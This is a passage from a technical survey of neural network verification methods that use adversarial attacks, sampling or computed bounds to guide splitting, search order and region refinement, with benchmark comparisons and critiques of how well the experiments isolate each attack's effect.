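Zhu and colleagues tested Agrify on 100 images per network at a radius of 15/255. MIPVerify, the exact verifier from the 2017 paper on mixed integer programming, also looks for the smallest perturbation. Venus only decides whether a counterexample exists within the radius. The times below are total seconds for all the images.

| MNIST network (hidden neurons) | Images with a counterexample | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
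|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 24 | 96 of 99 | 203 | 1,452 | 50 |
| 40 + 20 | 87 of 99 | 566 | 2,262 | 67 |
| 512 + 512 | 83 of 99 | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 |
| 500, trained to be robust | 4 of 98 | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 |

A fourth tool, Neurify, took 799 seconds on the smallest network and ran out of time or memory on the others. On two small FashionMNIST networks, Agrify was 4.4 and 3.2 times as fast as MIPVerify.

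The paper reports that Agrify achieves speed-ups of up to 69 times, but the largest speed-up calculated from the printed totals is 35.5 times, over MIPVerify on the last network. The paper also describes Agrify as superior on all four MNIST networks, but Venus was four to eight times as fast as Agrify on the other three.

The attack can't explain the largest speed-up. On the last network, 94 of the 98 images had no counterexample within ε, so any adversarial example that PGD found for them was farther than ε. For these images, the attack couldn't have given tighter bounds than ε, which MIPVerify already had. A more likely cause is that Agrify computes neuron bounds by propagation, whereas MIPVerify can call a solver for them, which takes much longer.

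The attack may have helped on the first three networks, where most images had counterexamples, but the speed-ups over MIPVerify on those networks were only 2.8 to 7.2 times. Running Agrify with ε in place of r would show how much of the speed-up came from the attack.

### Alternating attacks, proofs and splits

A verifier that can't prove a property on the whole region can divide the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes input splits, which cut the input region into parts, from neuron splits, which fix one ReLU as on or off. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses neuron splits because they work better when a network has many inputs.

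Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, use input splits. Their tool, Charon, attacks each region before trying to prove it safe, much as CLEVEREST-NN attacks each abstract network before running Marabou. For a given region, Charon works as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a point x* where the correct class has the smallest lead over the others.
2. If the lead is zero or negative, return x* as a counterexample.
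3. Otherwise, use x* to choose an over-approximation, and try to prove the property with it.
4. If the proof fails, use x* to choose where to cut the region in two, and repeat the procedure on each part.

In the third step, Charon selects either intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that represent dependencies between neurons. It can also use several of these shapes together, which is slower but more precise.

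A learned policy makes both choices from four numbers: the distance from the centre of the region to x*, the correct class's lead at x*, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the region. It cuts across either the longest side or the input with the most influence on the correct class's score. The cut can pass through the centre, x*, or any point between them. Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on 12 ACAS Xu properties by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce the total solving time. They then used it on image networks.

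PGD often ends at a corner of the region. Every corner is equally far from the centre along a given input dimension, so the policy can use x* only to choose which side of the centre to cut on. The size of the lead may be more informative, since a small lead suggests that the proof needs a more precise over-approximation.

A poor x* can't make a proof wrong, because the two parts always cover the whole region. But it could keep the procedure from ending, since PGD might miss a real violation however small the parts become. Anderson and colleagues therefore also accept x* as a violation if the correct class leads by no more than a small δ. In a small enough region, all the computed outputs are close together, so either the proof succeeds or the lead at x* is below δ. Proofs remain exact, but the network may still classify a reported violation correctly.

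The test used 602 queries on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. To solve a query, a verifier had to determine whether brightening an image's lighter pixels could change its class. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, Charon solved 84.7% more queries than the earlier verifier AI² did with single zonotopes, and 59.7% more than AI² did with up to 64 zonotopes at once. On the 585 queries for fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

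Charon also found counterexamples for 123 of those 585 queries, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none. This is good evidence that a verifier should include an attack, but a single attack before the first proof might have found many of the same counterexamples.

To measure the effect of the learned policy, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with ReluVal on the properties that hold. ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many of these properties as Charon did. But ReluVal also uses a different over-approximation, so the difference can't be attributed to the policy, let alone to x*.

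Later tools choose their splits without an attack point. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes splitting the input box either across its longest edge or across the input to which the computed bound is most sensitive. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy for choosing which ReLU to split.

### Uniform samples for early counterexamples

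*PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses random sampling where Charon uses PGD. The verifier samples points uniformly from the input region, runs the network on them, and stops if one violates the property. It chooses its splits by solving a relaxed version of the network, not by using the sampled points. In the relaxed version, each neuron's output may differ from its correct value, and the verifier splits on a neuron with a large difference in the earliest layer that has any.

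On image networks, which have hundreds of inputs, the samples are likely to help only if violations fill a fair share of the box.

The experiments don't show how much the sampling helped, because Khedr and colleagues tested variants with other relaxations and other rules for choosing neurons, but none without sampling. In a comparison of whole tools on 300 MNIST robustness properties, PEREGRiNN proved 206 within 300 seconds each. The next best tool, nnenum, proved 172, but it ran with its own adversarial search switched off.

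### Regions that contain only adversarial inputs

An attack can also supply the starting point for a proof of the opposite kind, that every input in some region is misclassified. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, build such regions with a method called PARADE:

1. Collect many adversarial examples for one image and one wrong class, and fit a box around them.
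2. Use a verifier to compute a linear lower bound L(x) on the wrong class's lead over the other classes.
3. If L is positive on the whole box, return the box.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box enough to raise the minimum of L part of the way to zero, and return to the second step.

The method raises the minimum only part of the way toward a positive value because the verifier's bound tightens as the box shrinks. Requiring a positive minimum at once would often remove more of the box than necessary.

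How the box shrinks also affects how much of it remains. Suppose L(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 on the unit square, where its minimum is −2. If all four sides move inward by the same amount, each must move by 0.4 to raise the minimum to zero, which leaves 4% of the area. PARADE moves each side separately to keep the total width as large as possible. It would raise only the lower limit of x₂, to 0.5, and keep half of the area.

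For changes to pixel values, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 2,500 examples with PGD and 2,500 with another gradient method, Frank-Wolfe. They varied the starting directions of the PGD runs, which helps because a box fitted around copies of a single corner would have no volume. For rotations, scaling and other geometric changes, they used random sampling, which they describe as the best available attack for this purpose. These changes have only three or four parameters, so 15,000 or 50,000 samples cover the space well.

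The attacks on pixel values succeeded for 194 pairs of an image and a wrong class. PARADE found a region with more than 1,000 adversarial images for 193 of these pairs, compared with 141 when all sides of the box moved equally. For geometric changes, PARADE succeeded on 356 of 392 pairs, while a baseline that cut the starting box into equal parts without shrinking them succeeded on 33.

On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the median region for pixel changes contained about 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to find. That is still a tiny part of the original box. At the radius of 0.008, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take about five levels, so the box contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

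A poor set of attack points can make the final region small, but it can't make the proof wrong, because the verifier checks the whole box. Sampling alone doesn't give this guarantee. Dimitrov and colleagues used sampling to find 24 regions of geometric changes in which, on average, 95.5% of sampled inputs were adversarial. They then sampled a small part of each region, at the corner closest to the original image. Fewer than half of these inputs were adversarial in 14 regions, including nine where none were.

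Both baselines started from the same attack results as PARADE, so the comparison tests how each method shrinks the box, not how the attack points were chosen.

### Searching first where a violation looks likely

A verifier that has divided a problem must also decide which part to examine next. If the property holds, the order should matter little because the verifier must settle every part. A good order can help the verifier find a counterexample early when the property is false.

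ABONN, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, makes this choice from computed bounds. It splits on ReLUs and gives each unresolved subproblem the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · b/b_min.

Here depth is the number of splits so far and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The verifier's bound b is negative when a proof fails, and b_min is the lowest such bound. A very negative bound suggests a serious violation. Depth matters because bounds get tighter with each split, so a failed proof deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real violation.

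With the recommended λ = 0.5, the bound affects the score much more than depth does. In a network with 4,852 ReLUs, 20 splits add only 0.002 to the score. ABONN mostly explores the branches with higher scores, but it sometimes visits less-explored ones in case the scores are misleading.

The baseline used the same verifier and the same rule for choosing ReLUs as ABONN, but examined subproblems in the order they arose, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 queries and the baseline solved 76. On two MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 of 216 and the baseline solved 154. In the detailed results for one CIFAR-10 network and one MNIST network, ABONN was clearly better at finding violations. On the MNIST network, it took about as long as the baseline when the property held.

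The baseline, as the paper describes it, doesn't run PGD first. An initial attack might have found some of the violations that ABONN found through its ordering, which would reduce ABONN's advantage. α,β-CROWN, which normally includes an attack, solved 110 of the CIFAR-10 queries, so an attack alone may not have been enough.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, Oliva, that uses the same two signals. One version always takes the subproblem with the highest score. The other often tries less promising subproblems at first, but less often as the search goes on. Because it chooses randomly, a second run can succeed where the first failed. On 690 queries, Oliva's largest speed-ups were 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, and it was particularly efficient on queries with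 counterexamples.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by splitting on several ReLUs at once. Along any path of splits, the subproblems eventually become easy enough to prove and stay that way. The verifier can therefore jump ahead and then narrow down the depth at which proofs begin to succeed. If that depth is 20, testing depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and then repeatedly halving the gap between 16 and 32 takes about ten tests instead of 20. An enhanced version uses the results of solved subproblems to estimate the depth.

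### Removing inputs that are provably safe

Computed bounds can also shrink the region directly. For the toy network from the first section, linear bounds proved that z₁ − z₂ is at least (33x₁ + 12x₂ − 5)/7. This was not enough to prove that z₁ exceeds z₂ on the whole unit square, but it means a violation is possible only where 33x₁ + 12x₂ is at most 5. That region is a triangle with about 3% of the square's area, so the verifier can discard the other 97%.

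The triangle fits in a box where x₁ is at most 5/33 and x₂ is at most 5/12. In this smaller box, the input to the ReLU for h₂ ranges from −5/3 to 5/11, and the ReLU's upper line is much closer to the true function. The new lower bound on z₁ − z₂ is (75x₁ + 12x₂ + 9)/14, which is always positive. This completes the proof without the split on h₂ that was needed before.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, do this with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each input as a centre plus a weighted sum of factors β, each between −1 and 1. The computed outputs depend on the same factors, plus extra ones for the approximation error:

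y = c + Gβ + Eγ.

If the unsafe outputs are those with Ay ≤ v, every unsafe input must satisfy

AGβ ≤ v − Ac + |AE|·1,

where the last term adds up the absolute values in each row of AE, to allow for the largest possible error. The verifier keeps only the inputs that satisfy this condition, computes new bounds for them, and repeats. If the bounds are loose, it removes less of the region, but it never removes an unsafe input.

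Koller and colleagues tested their verifier with and without this refinement. The averages below cover only queries that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without | Subproblems with | Solved without | Solved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1,611 | 652 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| safenlp (sentence classification) | 4,402 | 1,529 | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| cora (image classification) | 3.5 | 1 | 40.0% | 81.1% |

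On the cora benchmark, the number of counterexamples found rose from 54 to 128, while the number of proofs stayed at 18. A smaller region evidently helps the search for counterexamples as well as the proofs. However, the refinement takes time, which slightly raised the average run time on ACAS Xu from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, although the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On a benchmark with only two inputs, the refinement nearly doubled the average time.

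The verifier can also use the same bounds to find possible counterexamples. It finds the factors that push the computed outputs furthest into the unsafe set, then runs the network on the corresponding input. On safenlp, this found 647 counterexamples within 50 rounds, compared with 257 for the fast gradient sign method. The paper doesn't compare this method with PGD, which is a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method.

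### Which experiments isolate the attack?

None of these studies removes the attack, or replaces its points with random ones, while keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Method | What guides the choice | What the experiments compare |
|---|---|---|
| Agrify | Distance of a PGD example | Whole tools |
| Charon | PGD point, through a learned policy | Whole tools |
| PEREGRiNN | Uniform samples for early violations; a relaxed network for splits | Relaxations and neuron order; whole tools |
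| PARADE | Gradient attacks for pixels; random samples for geometric changes | Ways to shrink or divide the same starting box |
| ABONN | Computed bounds and depth | Orders of search with the same verifier; whole tools |
| Koller and colleagues | Computed bounds | Refinement on and off; split rules; two searches for violations |

The closest evidence comes from another test by Koller and colleagues, who compared two rules for choosing a split. One uses the network's gradient at the centre of the region, the same kind of local information a gradient attack uses. The other measures how much each input or neuron contributes to the size of the computed output set. Switching from the first rule to the second reduced the average number of subproblems from 8,581 to 620 on ACAS Xu and from 6,334 to 1,478 on safenlp. Splitting helps mainly by tightening loose bounds, and a gradient at one point shows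 how the output changes there but not where the bounds are loose.

This result doesn't rule out a benefit from PGD, since Charon's policy uses the lead at x* as well as the gradient. One could test for a benefit directly in Charon by replacing x* with the best of an equal number of uniform samples, retraining the policy, and counting the splits needed on properties that hold, since these have no counterexample that could end the search early.
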